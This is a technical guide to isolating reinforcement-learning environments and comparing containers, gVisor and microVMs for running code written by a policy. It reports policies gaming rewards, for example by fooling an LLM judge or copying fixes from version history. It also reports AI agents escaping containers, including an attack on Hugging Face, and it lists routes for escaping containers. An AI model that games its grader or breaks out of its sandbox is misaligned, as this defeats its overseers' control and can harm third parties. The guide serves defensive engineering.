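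Policies find bugs in emulated games. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained policies to play Atari games with an evolution strategy, which in each round tried 798 randomly altered copies of the policy and combined the 50 best into the next one. In Q\*bert, a game about hopping between platforms, one policy completed the first level and then began jumping around, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level, the platforms blinked, and the score climbed to nearly a million, rolling over the game's counter many times because it only goes up to 99,999. The previous best had been around 24,000, according to Lehman and colleagues.

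The exploit was also unreliable. The same policy scored low in 22 of 30 evaluation runs that differed only in their starting conditions. Someone who watched three such runs would have had about a 39% chance of missing the exploit, (22/30)³. But it only earned the policy points and had no effect outside the game.

In a 1997 tournament, one program crashed others even though each of its actions was only a pair of numbers. Students at the University of Texas at Austin held the tournament, in which programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was a neural network trained by evolution, and its move encoding let it select extremely distant squares. Lehman and colleagues report that it won many games by immediately playing such a square. Its opponents expanded their stored boards to include the square, ran out of memory and forfeited. A fully stored board measuring a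 million squares on each side has 10¹² cells, which take up a terabyte at one byte per cell.

The network ran no code on its opponents' machines. The opponents limited neither the distance of a move nor the memory they used, and either limit is easy to add. A program can reject distant moves, or it can store only the occupied squares, so that memory use grows with the number of moves rather than their distance.

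Training in 2026 still produces exploits of this sort, now often aimed at the grader. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language model agents, describes an experiment that used its automatic verifier as the reward. In search tasks, the policy needed to make only one tool call that changed anything. It learned to fill that call with increasingly complex code, which led the language model judging the result to accept wrong answers. Adding a check on the style of the answer stopped the behaviour. The judge only read the code, so an environment with a judge like this can count as a simulator. If the judge has tools, however, the policy's text may cause it to use them, and the reviewer has to continue the trace through the judge.

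A SymPy grader runs the text it receives, even though that text looks like algebra. The text in *Gaia2* looked like code but never ran. A reviewer who judged by how the action looks would misclassify both.

Real code-executing environments offer easier shortcuts that don't depend on a bug. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models on software tasks retrieved the correct fix from the project's version history or copied a finished implementation from a leftover build folder. The developers deleted such material in response.

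### Code that the policy did not write

Cart Pole from Gymnasium is a numeric simulator. A package from an unknown author could offer the same two actions and four observations. Installing a Python package can run its build script, and importing it runs its code, before the policy takes any action. The four conditions restrict only what the policy can do through the environment, so they don't protect against a malicious author. Such an author also has a much easier job than a policy, because a malicious package can work the first time it runs and needs no training to find the right sequence of actions.

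For a small environment, the easiest fix is to read the code and pin the exact version with a cryptographic hash, so that a replaced file is detected. If nobody has time to read it, the package is untrusted code and needs isolation, however simple the environment's actions are. The same applies to every dependency the package installs.

Installed code does not necessarily run, though. *LEGO-RL* builds its training system on verl, whose mathematics grader had the eval flaw. But *LEGO-RL* takes its rewards from tests that run inside the sandbox, so its rollouts may never reach that grader. A reviewer can use a dependency warning to decide where to look, then use the trace to determine whether any action can reach the flawed code.

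Data files can run code too. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding them, and Python runs those instructions when it loads the file. *Python Security* advises never using pickle with untrusted data. YAML, a common format for configuration files, can also contain Python code, as OpenStack's *Avoid dangerous file parsing and object serialization libraries* explains. The usual Python library for YAML has a safe way to load files, but pickle has none. Even a numeric simulator can therefore run a stranger's code if it loads a saved policy, a set of recorded rollouts or a configuration file in one of these formats, and that code has all the permissions of the person who loads the file.

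The fix is to use formats that hold only data. JSON is enough for most settings and observations, and safetensors stores model weights as plain arrays of numbers. The choice of format matters most when a sandbox returns results to the trainer. If the trainer loads those results with pickle, a policy that has taken control of the sandbox can bypass the isolation by sending back a file that runs code on the training server.

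### Changes that require a new classification

A classification applies to one version of an environment. Six kinds of change call for a new trace:

- A new tool, because it adds a place where the policy's text can go. A search box may be harmless, while a "run this snippet" button is not.
- A new parser, even if it reads the same answers as before. Replacing a number check with parse_expr takes one line.
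- A new grader, including a language model judge that later gains tools.
- A new file format for levels, robots, saved models or results.
- A new or updated dependency.
- A new free-text field, such as an optional comment, because logging or display code may later interpret what the policy writes there.

Installing a dependency can change what code runs without any edit to the environment. The mathematics environment in TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, compares answers symbolically if Math-Verify is installed and uses a simpler comparison otherwise, so installing Math-Verify for an unrelated project could switch the grader. New data can also change what runs. The eval call in verl ran only for matrix answers, so a team that had trained on numerical problems could have triggered it by adding linear algebra problems.

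Automatic checks can catch some of these changes. The one that Astral documents flags every call to eval in a developer's own code and takes very little compute. It doesn't flag calls to parse_expr, which calls eval inside SymPy, so a team should also search for parse_expr, sympify, pickle and functions that start other programs. This search can't prove that an environment runs no code, but a new match is a good reason to repeat the trace.

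A short record saves the next reviewer from starting again. The example below is for an invented mathematics environment whose developers replaced an unsafe grader.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Environment and version | Competition mathematics, version 4 |
| What can the policy send? | One answer in LaTeX, up to 200 characters; no tools |
| Where does the action go? | Length check, grammar-based parser, SymPy object, comparison with the reference answer |
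| How does the environment compute the reward? | 1 if the two objects are equal, otherwise 0 |
| Does anything run text from the policy as code? | No; version 3 did, through parse_expr |
| What limits time and memory? | A separate process, which the system kills after 5 seconds or at 1 gigabyte |
| What comes from outside the team? | SymPy and Math-Verify at fixed versions; problems in JSON |
| What can change outside the simulated state? | Nothing except the observation, the reward and a log that stores answers as plain text |
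| Classification | Numeric simulator: the answer is a checked operand |
| Isolation | Unprivileged account without credentials |
| What would require a new review? | Any of the six changes above, or problems with a new type of answer |
| Reviewer and date | Name, 5 December 2026 |

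## What containers, application kernels and virtual machines each separate

Once a trace shows that an environment runs the policy's code, that code needs an isolation boundary. Containers, application kernels and virtual machines differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the code can reach, and following one system call shows how. Suppose the policy in a coding task runs `cat notes.txt`. Before `cat` can print the file, it has to make a system call to a kernel to open it.

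### An ordinary process and a container

With no isolation, cat puts the system call's number and the address of the file's path where the kernel will read them, then executes an instruction that switches the processor to a privileged mode and jumps into the host's kernel. The kernel follows the path one directory at a time, checks whether the user account may read the file, and returns a number called a file descriptor, which cat uses in later requests.

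An ordinary process shares the host's files, process list, network and kernel. It can read any file its account has permission to read, including a key left in a home directory, without exploiting a flaw. To exceed those permissions, it needs a kernel bug or a badly configured program with higher privileges. By default, very little limits its use of memory or the network.

In a container, the call goes to the same kernel, but a filter called seccomp checks it first. The filter is a short program that can refuse a system call based on its number. Docker's default filter blocks 40 to 50 of the roughly 340 calls, according to shayon.dev, but it has to allow opening a file. The kernel then looks up the path in the container's mount namespace, a private list of file systems, so `/etc/passwd` means the container's copy. Other namespaces do the same for processes, user accounts and network interfaces.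 Control groups cap the container's memory, processor time and number of processes, which protects other programs on the machine from a runaway program but does not prevent an escape.

A bug in any call that the filter allows can give the policy's code control of the host's kernel. A mistake by the software that sets up the container can also expose the host. A January 2024 update to runc, the program that starts most containers, fixed a flaw that left a file descriptor open when runc handed over control. Code in the container could reach the host's files through that descriptor even though the mount namespace was intact. Three more flaws in 2025 let containers write to protected paths on the host. Developers sometimes weaken the boundary by turning on Docker's privileged mode, often to nest a second sandbox inside the first. This removes the filter and gives the container access to the host's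 devices.

A tighter system call filter would help, but coding tasks limit how tight it can be. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 different system calls, while a trivial program needs 15. A policy that can install and run any software needs close to the full set.

### gVisor

gVisor puts a second kernel between cat and the host. This program, the Sentry, reimplements Linux's system calls in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. Bogomolov (2023), in *Releasing Systrap*, describes how it intercepts them. A seccomp filter turns each system call into a signal, and the signal's handler writes the request into memory shared with the Sentry. Where the program's code follows a common pattern, gVisor then replaces the original instructions with a direct jump, so later calls from the same place skip the signal.

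The Sentry looks up `notes.txt` with its own file system code. In the original design, it could not open host files at all, so a separate process called the Gofer opened them for it. *Faster filesystem access with Directfs* (Ranjan, 2023) explains the present default, in which the Gofer hands over descriptors for the container's directories at the start and the Sentry opens files beneath them itself. The Sentry can't follow a symbolic link or move up out of those directories. Ranjan acknowledges that gVisor now relies less on its system-call filter and more on Linux's own file isolation. Ray instead packs a whole software image into one file that gVisor mounts inside the Sentry, so most of the file system code that handles the image runs there too.

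To escape, the policy's code would have to take over the Sentry and then exploit the host's kernel through the few calls the Sentry can make. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) counted 55 such calls, which the Sentry used to provide 211 to the programs inside. The count in 2026 is about 70. The Sentry and the host's kernel share no code, according to gVisor's security documentation, so one bug is unlikely to defeat both. The search that crashed one of DeepSeek's kernels read a special file that the kernel generates. Under gVisor, the Sentry generates such files, and some of their contents are made up.

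gVisor does not prevent attacks that infer secrets from the processor's timing, and it can't protect anything that its configuration lets the sandbox reach. It also can't help if a flaw in the surrounding container software starts the container without it.

### Virtual machines and dedicated hosts

A virtual machine runs a second kernel in a guest mode provided by modern processors. In this mode, the kernel appears to have full privilege and can serve the guest's programs and manage their memory without involving the host. The processor translates every memory address twice. The guest kernel's tables map a program's address to what the guest treats as a physical address, and a second set of tables, which only the host can change, maps that to a real physical address. If the second set has no entry for some part of the host's memory, the guest cannot address it, even if the policy has full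 control of the guest's kernel.

When the guest tries something it can't do alone, such as using a disk, the processor stops it and returns control to the host. This is called a VM exit. On Linux, KVM, part of the host's kernel, handles some exits and passes others to the virtual machine monitor, an ordinary process that imitates the guest's hardware.

In a Firecracker microVM, cat's request goes to the guest kernel, which looks up the path and checks permissions in its own file system. If the information it needs is already in the guest's memory, the host isn't involved. Otherwise, the guest kernel asks its virtual disk for blocks by number, without sending the path, and the Firecracker process reads them from a disk image on the host. Agache and colleagues chose block access over sharing a host directory because file systems are large and complicated, and a guest that can only request blocks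 never runs most of the host's file system code.

A policy with administrator rights inside the guest can put any data into those requests. The remaining attack surface is therefore the code that interprets them: KVM, the monitor and the emulated devices. The amount of code depends on the monitor. QEMU, the traditional monitor, had more than 1.4 million lines of code and over 40 emulated devices in 2020. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines, mostly in the memory-safe language Rust, and emulated only disks, network cards, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller. KVM adds another 120,000 lines in either case.

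Firecracker also runs inside its own container-like jail, with a filter that allows 24 system calls, so an attacker who took over Firecracker would still have to escape the jail. A bug in KVM would be worse because KVM is part of the host's kernel. If the guest's kernel crashes, only that rollout ends.

Virtual machines on the same host still share processors and caches, so code in one can try to infer another's data from timing. Agache and colleagues turn off hyperthreading, which runs two programs on one processor core, and avoid sharing memory between guests. They leave defenses against attacks based on power use and temperature to other parts of the system. A microVM also doesn't restrict network traffic unless someone configures it to, and it doesn't stop the policy from tampering with tests inside the guest.

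Kata Containers wraps a virtual machine so that ordinary container tools can start it. File access follows the same path when the files are on a virtual disk. Kata can also share a host directory with the guest. In that case, a helper process on the host receives the file's name and opens the file, so a policy can attack the helper too.

A full virtual machine handles the call in the same way as a microVM, usually with a larger monitor. The extra code lets it boot Windows and use unusual hardware. Reviewers can reduce the attack surface by removing devices that the task doesn't need. Cloud customers can't do this, although providers are shrinking the monitor's code too. According to IT Brief UK, AWS has added a Rust component to its hypervisor that controls access to each virtual machine's memory and devices.

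On a dedicated host, cat's request goes straight to that machine's kernel, as it would for an ordinary process. The protection comes from keeping nothing else of value on the machine. Code that takes over the machine must still cross a network to reach anything else, so an escape requires a vulnerable service at the other end, a stolen credential or a mistake in the network rules. A dedicated host doesn't separate rollouts that share it, and damage to its disk or firmware can outlast a rollout, so teams still need a second isolation mechanism inside it or have to reinstall the machine between uses.

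### WebAssembly and other language runtimes

A WebAssembly program can't make system calls, so it could open the file only through a function supplied by the host program. To escape, it would need to exploit a bug in that function or in the runtime. WebAssembly suits small programs in a known language. Python now has supported WebAssembly builds, and there are versions of NumPy and pandas, but a coding task may also need a compiler, a package manager and a database. Agache and colleagues rejected language runtimes for Amazon's cloud functions because customers could upload any Linux program. Runtimes that hold several programs in one process are also more exposed to timing attacks.

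### Start-up time, memory and slowdown

The most detailed public measurements are several years old. Young and colleagues tested gVisor on a machine with 16 cores, and Agache and colleagues tested Firecracker, which they built, on a rented physical server with 48 cores.

| Operation | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Start and remove one container | runc 1.01 s; gVisor 1.12 s | 2019, through Docker |
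| Start a microVM | 99% of starts within 146 ms | 2020, Firecracker, 50 at a time, already configured |
| Extra memory per virtual machine | Firecracker 3 MB; QEMU 131 MB | 2020, the monitor only |
| Read the time of day | runc 0.29 µs; gVisor 0.63 µs | 2019, handled inside the Sentry |
| Open and close a file | runc 2.4 µs; gVisor 518 µs | 2019, through the Gofer |
| Open and close a file | gVisor 28.4 µs | 2019, file held in the Sentry's memory |
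| Random 4-kilobyte disk reads | hardware over 340,000 a second; Firecracker 13,000 | 2020 |
| Receive data over a local connection | host 44 Gb/s; Firecracker 16 Gb/s | 2020, one stream |

Firecracker's start-up figure covers starting the virtual machine, but not loading a coding task's files and tools. The test used a stripped-down kernel that started a tiny program, which only signalled that it was running. Ubuntu's standard kernel took another 900 milliseconds. The memory figure also leaves out the guest's kernel, which uses part of the memory assigned to the virtual machine.

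Amazon hides the start-up time by keeping some booted microVMs waiting. The average number it needs is the rate of new requests multiplied by the time each machine takes to start. One unit of DeepSeek's platform handles 3 million sandboxes a day, or about 35 a second. At that rate, a pool needs an average of four or five microVMs if each takes 125 milliseconds to start, and more than 1,000 if preparing the task's software increases this to 30 seconds.

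For gVisor, opening files was by far the worst result. A test suite that opens 20,000 files would have taken about 10 seconds to open them in 2019, compared with a twentieth of a second in an ordinary container. gVisor's developers have since replaced the Sentry's file system layer, which by their account halved the overhead. In 2023 they began keeping changes to a container's files in memory by default (Ranjan, 2023, *Rootfs Overlay*). Letting the Sentry open files directly then more than doubled the speed of one common file operation and cut the running time of realistic workloads by 12%. These gains were measured with different tests, so multiplying them together and applying the result to the 518 microseconds would be wrong.

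gVisor's *Performance Guide* doesn't supply a current figure either, because most of its data come from an older and slower way of intercepting calls. It does explain where to expect a slowdown. The program's instructions run directly on the processor, so pure calculation costs nothing extra, while system calls, file operations and network traffic do. Engineers at the payments company Ant Group put the interception at about 800 nanoseconds per call, against 70 for an ordinary system call, in a post for gVisor (2021). A policy that compiles a large project will notice this far more than one that trains a small classifier.

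Ray's documentation gives gVisor's start-up time as tens of milliseconds but includes no measurement. This is compatible with the one-second result from 2019, because Docker accounted for most of that second.

### Does code still work under gVisor?

Because gVisor reimplements Linux, a correct program can fail under it. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports the largest published test of this. The three engineers ran 74,379 cases from ten collections of programming tasks both in an ordinary container ("native" below) and under gVisor. They run millions of gVisor sandboxes a day for reinforcement learning and wrote the post for gVisor's own website, so they had some reason to want a good result, but they published the figures for each collection.

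| Collection | Cases | Native pass rate | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes | Final difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| terminal-bench2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% | −2.25 |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 1,632 | 70.16% | 72.49% | 73.16% | +3.00 |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% | −0.92 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 93.00% | 92.67% | 93.00% | 0 |
| SWE-bench Not Verified | 1,794 | 97.94% | 97.94% | 97.94% | 0 |
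| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 90.15% | 90.97% | 90.97% | +0.82 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 100.00% | 99.60% | 100.00% | 0 |
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 86.75% | 88.27% | 88.27% | +1.52 |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 83.33% | 83.33% | 83.77% | +0.44 |
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% | −0.06 |
| All | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% | +0.13 |

The fixes recovered about 1,280 cases. Many of the failures came from a handful of projects, so one fix could recover hundreds of cases. Three collections still lagged afterwards: terminal-bench2 by two cases, SWE-smith by about 23, and Multi-SWE-RL by about 65. Multi-SWE-RL's pass rate is low in both arrangements because Tencent was still adapting its evaluation software to that collection.

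The overall lead of 0.13 points for gVisor is not evidence that programs work better there. It is the net result of about 186 more cases passed in the collections where gVisor came out ahead and about 90 fewer in the three where it lagged. Gains and losses can also cancel out within a collection. For a team whose tasks resemble Multi-SWE-RL, that row is more relevant than the last one.

Tan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 representative cases in depth and sorted the causes into six types:

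- Bugs in gVisor. One made tmux, a program that manages terminal sessions, use 96.6% of a processor core while doing nothing.
- Missing system calls or special files. One project failed 16 tests because gVisor lacked a call that copies part of a file.
- Differences in the precision of clocks and timers, only some of which call for a change to gVisor.
- Race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. gVisor's slower system calls made some of these more frequent.
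- Differences in the setup, such as the wrong version of Java or a blocked network connection.
- Faulty tests.

The native column shows why a baseline is needed. More than 13% of cases failed in an ordinary container, and a team that had only run gVisor could have blamed gVisor for all of those failures. One Android build failed repeatedly under gVisor because one part of the build was deleting a directory while another was writing to it. When the engineers then ran the build natively, it failed five times out of seven. Splitting the build command in two solved the problem.

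A single native run is not always enough to tell whether gVisor caused a test failure. One test in Jekyll, a website generator, failed about a third of the time in any environment because it depended on the random order in which the tests ran. If someone runs such a test once natively and once under gVisor, the chance that it passes natively and fails under gVisor is 2/3 × 1/3, or about 22%. Running the test several times in each environment makes wrongly blaming gVisor much less likely.

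In training, these failures corrupt the reward. Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts solve a task and the algorithm is GRPO. Each correct rollout should receive an advantage of 0.97. If the sandbox makes one of them fail its tests, that rollout instead receives

−√(7 × 15 / (16 × 9)) ≈ −0.85,

and training pushes the policy away from a correct solution. If the sandbox makes all 16 fail, every reward is equal and the policy learns nothing from the task. A missing system call may have a subtler effect, because the policy can earn reward by avoiding that call and so pick up a habit that is useful only in this sandbox. These failures are harder to handle than sandboxes that never start, which a team can discard, since they look exactly like an ordinary wrong answer.

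The practical remedy is to run each task's known solution several times in both the sandbox and an ordinary container before training begins, and to repair or drop the tasks that fail. The ordinary container runs should happen on a disposable machine and never include code written by the policy.

Tencent's test didn't include microVMs. These run a real Linux kernel, so missing system calls should be much rarer, and Agache and colleagues found no software that failed in Firecracker except programs that needed particular hardware. But when Amazon moved its customers' functions to Firecracker, the change in timing exposed minor bugs in its own software and in a widely used web library, so a baseline is useful for microVMs too.

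### Do microVMs need bare-metal hosts?

Tan and colleagues also argue that gVisor is much cheaper because it runs inside ordinary rented virtual machines, while microVMs "must run on bare-metal hosts", meaning physical servers without a provider's hypervisor. This argument goes back at least to gVisor's *Platform Portability* (2020). It depends on whether cloud providers offer nested virtualization, which lets a customer start virtual machines inside a rented one.

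AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure all support nested virtualization on some ordinary virtual machines. AWS, the largest provider, added it on February 12, 2026, according to *I tried nested virtualization which is now available on instances other than bare metal* (Akaike, 2026). Until then, its customers needed bare metal, as InfoQ (2026) confirms. The change was easy to miss. *Revisiting Google Cloud Performance for KVM-based CI* (2026), which an engineer posted the next day, still said that AWS had no support, but found that Google's ordinary virtual machines did. Azure lists nested virtualization as a feature of a common machine type. Tencent's claim was therefore out of date for AWS when it appeared in April 2026, and too broad for Google and Azure.

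Nested virtualization, which runs a virtual machine inside a rented one, is slower and works on only some cloud machines. When the inner machine needs its virtual disk, control passes first to the provider's hypervisor and then to the customer's, which takes extra time. Google Cloud warns of a slowdown of 10% or more for computation, and possibly more for disk and network use. A 10% loss of speed makes the same work take about 11% longer (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11), which adds about 11% to the bill for a machine rented by the hour. Google doesn't support nested virtualization on its AMD and Arm machines or its cheaper E2 series. AWS's *Use nested virtualization to run hypervisors in Amazon EC2 instances* lists only Intel machines. AWS doesn't charge extra for the feature, but suggests considering bare metal for demanding workloads.

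gVisor's *Changing Platforms* advises against nested virtualization in production, citing poor performance and past security flaws. gVisor is a competing approach, but the security concern is reasonable because nesting makes the outer hypervisor more complicated. AWS takes responsibility for separating its customers' machines from one another, but customers are responsible for the inner hypervisor and have to keep it patched.

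Much of the expense of bare metal comes from having to rent a whole server, which matters to a team running ten sandboxes but hardly at all to one running thousands. Bare metal also suits gVisor, whose *Production guide* recommends it for the best performance and treats virtual machines as the second choice. A team can also avoid nesting by renting an ordinary virtual machine for each rollout, though these usually take seconds or longer to start.

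### When the code needs a GPU

Most coding tasks don't need a GPU in the sandbox, because the policy itself runs on GPUs on the trusted side of the boundary. However, if a task asks the policy to write fast GPU code, the sandbox needs access to a device with its own memory and a large, complicated driver.

In an ordinary container, the policy's program directly calls the GPU driver in the host's kernel. gVisor checks the program's requests and forwards those it supports to the same driver. The policy's code may therefore be able to reach a flaw in the driver, so gVisor protects the host less well than it does for a task without a GPU. gVisor also has to keep up with changes to the driver's interface between versions.

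A virtual machine can take over a whole GPU, which is called passthrough. The GPU's driver then runs in the guest's kernel, and a separate hardware unit on the host limits which memory the GPU can read or write. This keeps the driver's flaws inside the guest but exposes the GPU and its firmware to the guest. Firecracker omits passthrough to stay small, while QEMU and Cloud Hypervisor, a monitor related to Firecracker, support it. None of the machine types on AWS's list for nested virtualization has a GPU, so an AWS customer whose sandboxes need one must use either bare metal or a separate, ordinary GPU virtual machine for each sandbox.

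Giving every rollout its own GPU from start to finish would be expensive, since the policy spends most of the rollout reading and editing files. A team can instead run the policy's work in a sandbox without a GPU and send only the finished program to an isolated GPU machine for testing. That machine has to clear the GPU's memory between programs, or one rollout may be able to read data left by another.

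## Deciding when a hardware-isolated machine is required

The boundary around a code-executing environment doesn't always have to be a virtual machine. The argument for one goes like this:

1. The policy can run arbitrary native code, so it can attempt any system call.
2. The kernel that handles those calls also serves something worth protecting.
3. Kernels keep turning out to have flaws, and a policy may reach one through skill or through a very large number of attempts.
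4. A container leaves the policy's code on that shared kernel, so a container is not enough.

Each premise holds in some environments and fails in others, so a reviewer has to check them against the environment in question.

### Checking the premises

Some environments don't let the policy run native code. A WebAssembly program can't make system calls, and an interpreter for a small robot language has no operation that opens a file. The argument for hardware isolation doesn't apply to these environments, however capable the policy is. Forbidding certain shell commands doesn't have the same effect. If the policy can start Python, it can use the ctypes module to call the operating system's C library directly and make any system call that the container's filter allows.

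A team can also run the rollouts on a machine that holds nothing else, so that a program that escapes its container finds nothing of value. This works well unless the machine is shared. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, a guide to isolating untrusted code in Google's Kubernetes service, which runs containers on many machines, warns that a flaw in the host's kernel or the container software could let a container's code bring down the machine or read another customer's data. In reinforcement learning, the other containers on the machine are often the same team's rollouts. They may hold no secrets, but an escaped program could still corrupt their rewards by changing their files or tests.

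There is strong evidence that kernel flaws recur. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) lists 14 routes that attackers have used to escape from containers or gain privileges, most of them kernel features. The entry for BPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, cites flaws from 2020, 2021 and 2022. The entry for io_uring, an interface for fast input and output, cites two flaws from 2023 and one from 2024.

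Updating isolation software promptly removes known flaws but not unreported ones, and many products are slow to update. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the makers of isolation software such as runc and Firecracker typically had a fix ready when a flaw became public, but the sandbox products built on that software took from 0 to more than 471 days to adopt new versions. The delays also affect products that use virtual machines. The self-hosted version of E2B, a sandbox product that runs code in Firecracker virtual machines, used by default a Firecracker release that it had adopted 399 days earlier.

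Many policies in training are too weak to write a kernel exploit. They can still crash a kernel by accident, as DeepSeek's did with grep, but they are unlikely to take control of one by chance because that requires a precise sequence of steps. Stronger policies may not need to find a new flaw to escape. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a benchmark of container escapes, and its paper *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that advanced models often got out of misconfigured containers. A weak policy on a shared kernel therefore mainly puts work at risk, while a strong one could also steal or sabotage.

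Training rarely rewards escape itself, but an agent can sometimes earn its reward by escaping. OpenAI attributed the July attack on Hugging Face to its agents being fixated on solving a cybersecurity test.

### What a million rollouts a day does to a small risk

Suppose each rollout has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a damaging fault. At a million rollouts a day, the expected number of faults is

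1,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.1 a day,

or about one every ten days. The chance of getting through a 30-day training run without one is about 5% (e⁻³). A team that runs 1,000 rollouts a day would wait 27 years for its first fault, on average.

Scale also multiplies the cost of isolation, so a large number of rollouts does not by itself justify a stronger boundary. Let p be the amount by which the stronger boundary reduces the chance of a fault per rollout, H the cost of one fault, c the extra running cost per rollout and F the one-off cost of setting the boundary up. Over N rollouts, the boundary pays for itself if

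N(pH − c) > F.

If p is one in ten million, H is a million dollars, c is a tenth of a cent and F is 50,000 dollars, the boundary avoids an expected loss of 10 cents per rollout and pays for itself after about 505,000 rollouts. The large team reaches that number in half a day, and the small one in well over a year. If a fault costs only 5,000 dollars, the expected saving is a twentieth of a cent per rollout, which is less than the running cost, so the boundary doesn't pay for itself at any scale.

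These figures are invented, and p is the hardest to replace with a real one. To be 95% confident that the chance of a fault is below one in ten million, a team would need about 30 million rollouts without any fault. Even the large team would need a month to run that many, and training would have changed the policy by then. A reviewer can usually estimate H much better than p, so it makes sense to start with H.

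The kind of harm matters more than the number of faults. If a fault crashes a host with 3,200 containers once every ten days, the large team loses an average of 320 rollouts a day, or 0.03% of the total, and can run them again. A single theft of weights or credentials may do more harm than years of crashes because the team can't take back what was stolen.

### gVisor or a microVM?

For the reasons already given, an ordinary container is not enough for a capable policy on a shared machine. A virtual machine may still be unnecessary, because gVisor also keeps the policy's system calls from going straight to the host's kernel. Requiring hardware isolation is justified only if an application kernel like gVisor is also inadequate, and practitioners disagree about whether it is.

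Abhishek Bhardwaj, an engineer at OpenAI, argued for microVMs in a talk on July 1, 2026, according to the technology news site The Stack. He rejected ordinary processes and containers because both use the host's kernel. He objected to gVisor because an attacker could take it over and then use a second exploit against the host. In a microVM, an agent that controls the guest's kernel still has to break the virtualization software to reach the host. He acknowledged escape remains possible, and he ranked security above performance.

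gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* describes gVisor as a two-layer sandbox. Leaving aside the risk of a bug in KVM, Firecracker with its jail also has two layers, so the possibility of a two-step attack doesn't count against gVisor in particular. The comparison depends on how likely each layer is to fail, and nobody has measured that well.

The closest published comparison is by Andronchik and Lokhmakov, who tested five products with default settings on one Linux server. The third column shows how many of the 14 routes each product left reachable.

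| Product | Boundary | Routes reachable | Kernel inside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Application kernel | 5 | gVisor's own |
| E2B | microVM (Firecracker) | 7 | Separate guest kernel |
| microsandbox | microVM (libkrun) | 11 | Separate guest kernel |
| Daytona | Ordinary container (runc) | 11 | The host's |
| Arrakis | microVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 12 | Separate guest kernel |

These counts do not rank the products by safety, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to do so. A route can be reachable without being exploitable, and what an attacker gains by exploiting it depends on the product. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside Daytona has taken over the host, while one who does so inside microsandbox is still in a virtual machine.

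The table shows that readers can infer little about a product's configuration from the word "microVM" in its description. Arrakis, which Bhardwaj developed before he joined OpenAI, has the highest count partly because programs in the guest can reach KVM. The monitor in microsandbox ran without a system call filter, so an attacker who took it over would have more freedom than one who took over Firecracker. The engine in microsandbox, libkrun, has no published vulnerabilities, but this is weak evidence of security because its developers don't use fuzzing, which tests software with random input to find bugs.

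gVisor also needs neither administrator rights on the host nor nested virtualization, so it can run inside a team's existing containers, with hundreds of sandboxes on a machine. Ray uses gVisor for this reason, but its sandbox library is still an alpha release. Tencent's experience with millions of gVisor sandboxes a day is better evidence that the approach works at scale, though it shows more about compatibility and cost than about resistance to attack.

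*LEGO-RL* can run its sandboxes on Docker, Kubernetes or a cloud container service. These names don't identify the isolation boundary, because Kubernetes can start an ordinary container, a gVisor sandbox or a Kata virtual machine. The defences that *LEGO-RL* reports mostly protect the reward. For example, network access is controlled by a helper container that the agent can't modify. If the helper and the agent are ordinary containers on the same kernel, an agent that took over the kernel could remove this restriction.

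Others accept either a microVM or gVisor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs its tests on a platform called Hawk. METR's *Isolation Levels* describes a strict setting that uses microVMs on Amazon's Nitro hypervisor where the operator has enabled them and gVisor elsewhere. Hawk automatically uses gVisor for some sandboxes that can't run on Nitro, such as those that need a shared volume. If neither is available, Hawk rejects the run. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) also accepts gVisor or Kata for code that agents write, but it reports no measurements.

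For most training on coding tasks, a well-maintained gVisor sandbox is defensible. A microVM is the better default for a policy with strong hacking skills, because the host's kernel handles none of the guest's ordinary system calls. It also suits tasks that need features gVisor lacks. Neither one makes up for a poorly secured network connection. The Stack reports that the agents in the July attack got out through a flaw in a package proxy that OpenAI had deliberately let them reach.

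### What OpenAI requires and what governments recommend

OpenAI tightened its isolation rules after that attack. According to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), it first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a limited way to execute code and reviewed the remaining workloads individually.

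The new rules require stronger isolation for workloads that run model-generated or otherwise untrusted code, and for software that could be compromised while processing a model's output. The second requirement can apply to environments that don't count as code-executing. An environment that never runs the policy's text as code might still pass it to a complicated parser written in C, and a capable policy might find a flaw there. A policy in Cart Pole has almost no opportunity to do this because it can only output 0 or 1.

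OpenAI applies its strictest safeguards to its cyber models, all other cyber-related work, and Astra, a model it was developing and believed might have critical cyber capabilities. It describes great cost and delays, and many Astra workloads were still on hold when it published the rules. OpenAI doesn't name the isolation technology, so it's unclear whether it would accept gVisor.

Matching isolation to capability is difficult during training because the policy may be much more capable at the end of a run than at the start. A team should choose the boundary for the policy it expects to end up with, or pause at fixed points to test the policy and reconsider the boundary.

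AISI's guidance also depends on risk. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes testing AI agents in Docker containers, on a Kubernetes cluster or, for high-risk evaluations, in Proxmox virtual machines. Its protocol rates isolation separately for the tools the model can use, host protection and network access. Senior staff and technical leads then decide case by case. When AISI released the toolkit, it was mainly concerned about agents accidentally damaging infrastructure. AISI's broader engineering playbook, released in June 2026, still matches containment to the risk of the work.

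AISI wrote this guidance for evaluations. Training usually involves many more rollouts and a model that keeps changing, so a boundary that is strong enough for an evaluation may be too weak for training on the same task.

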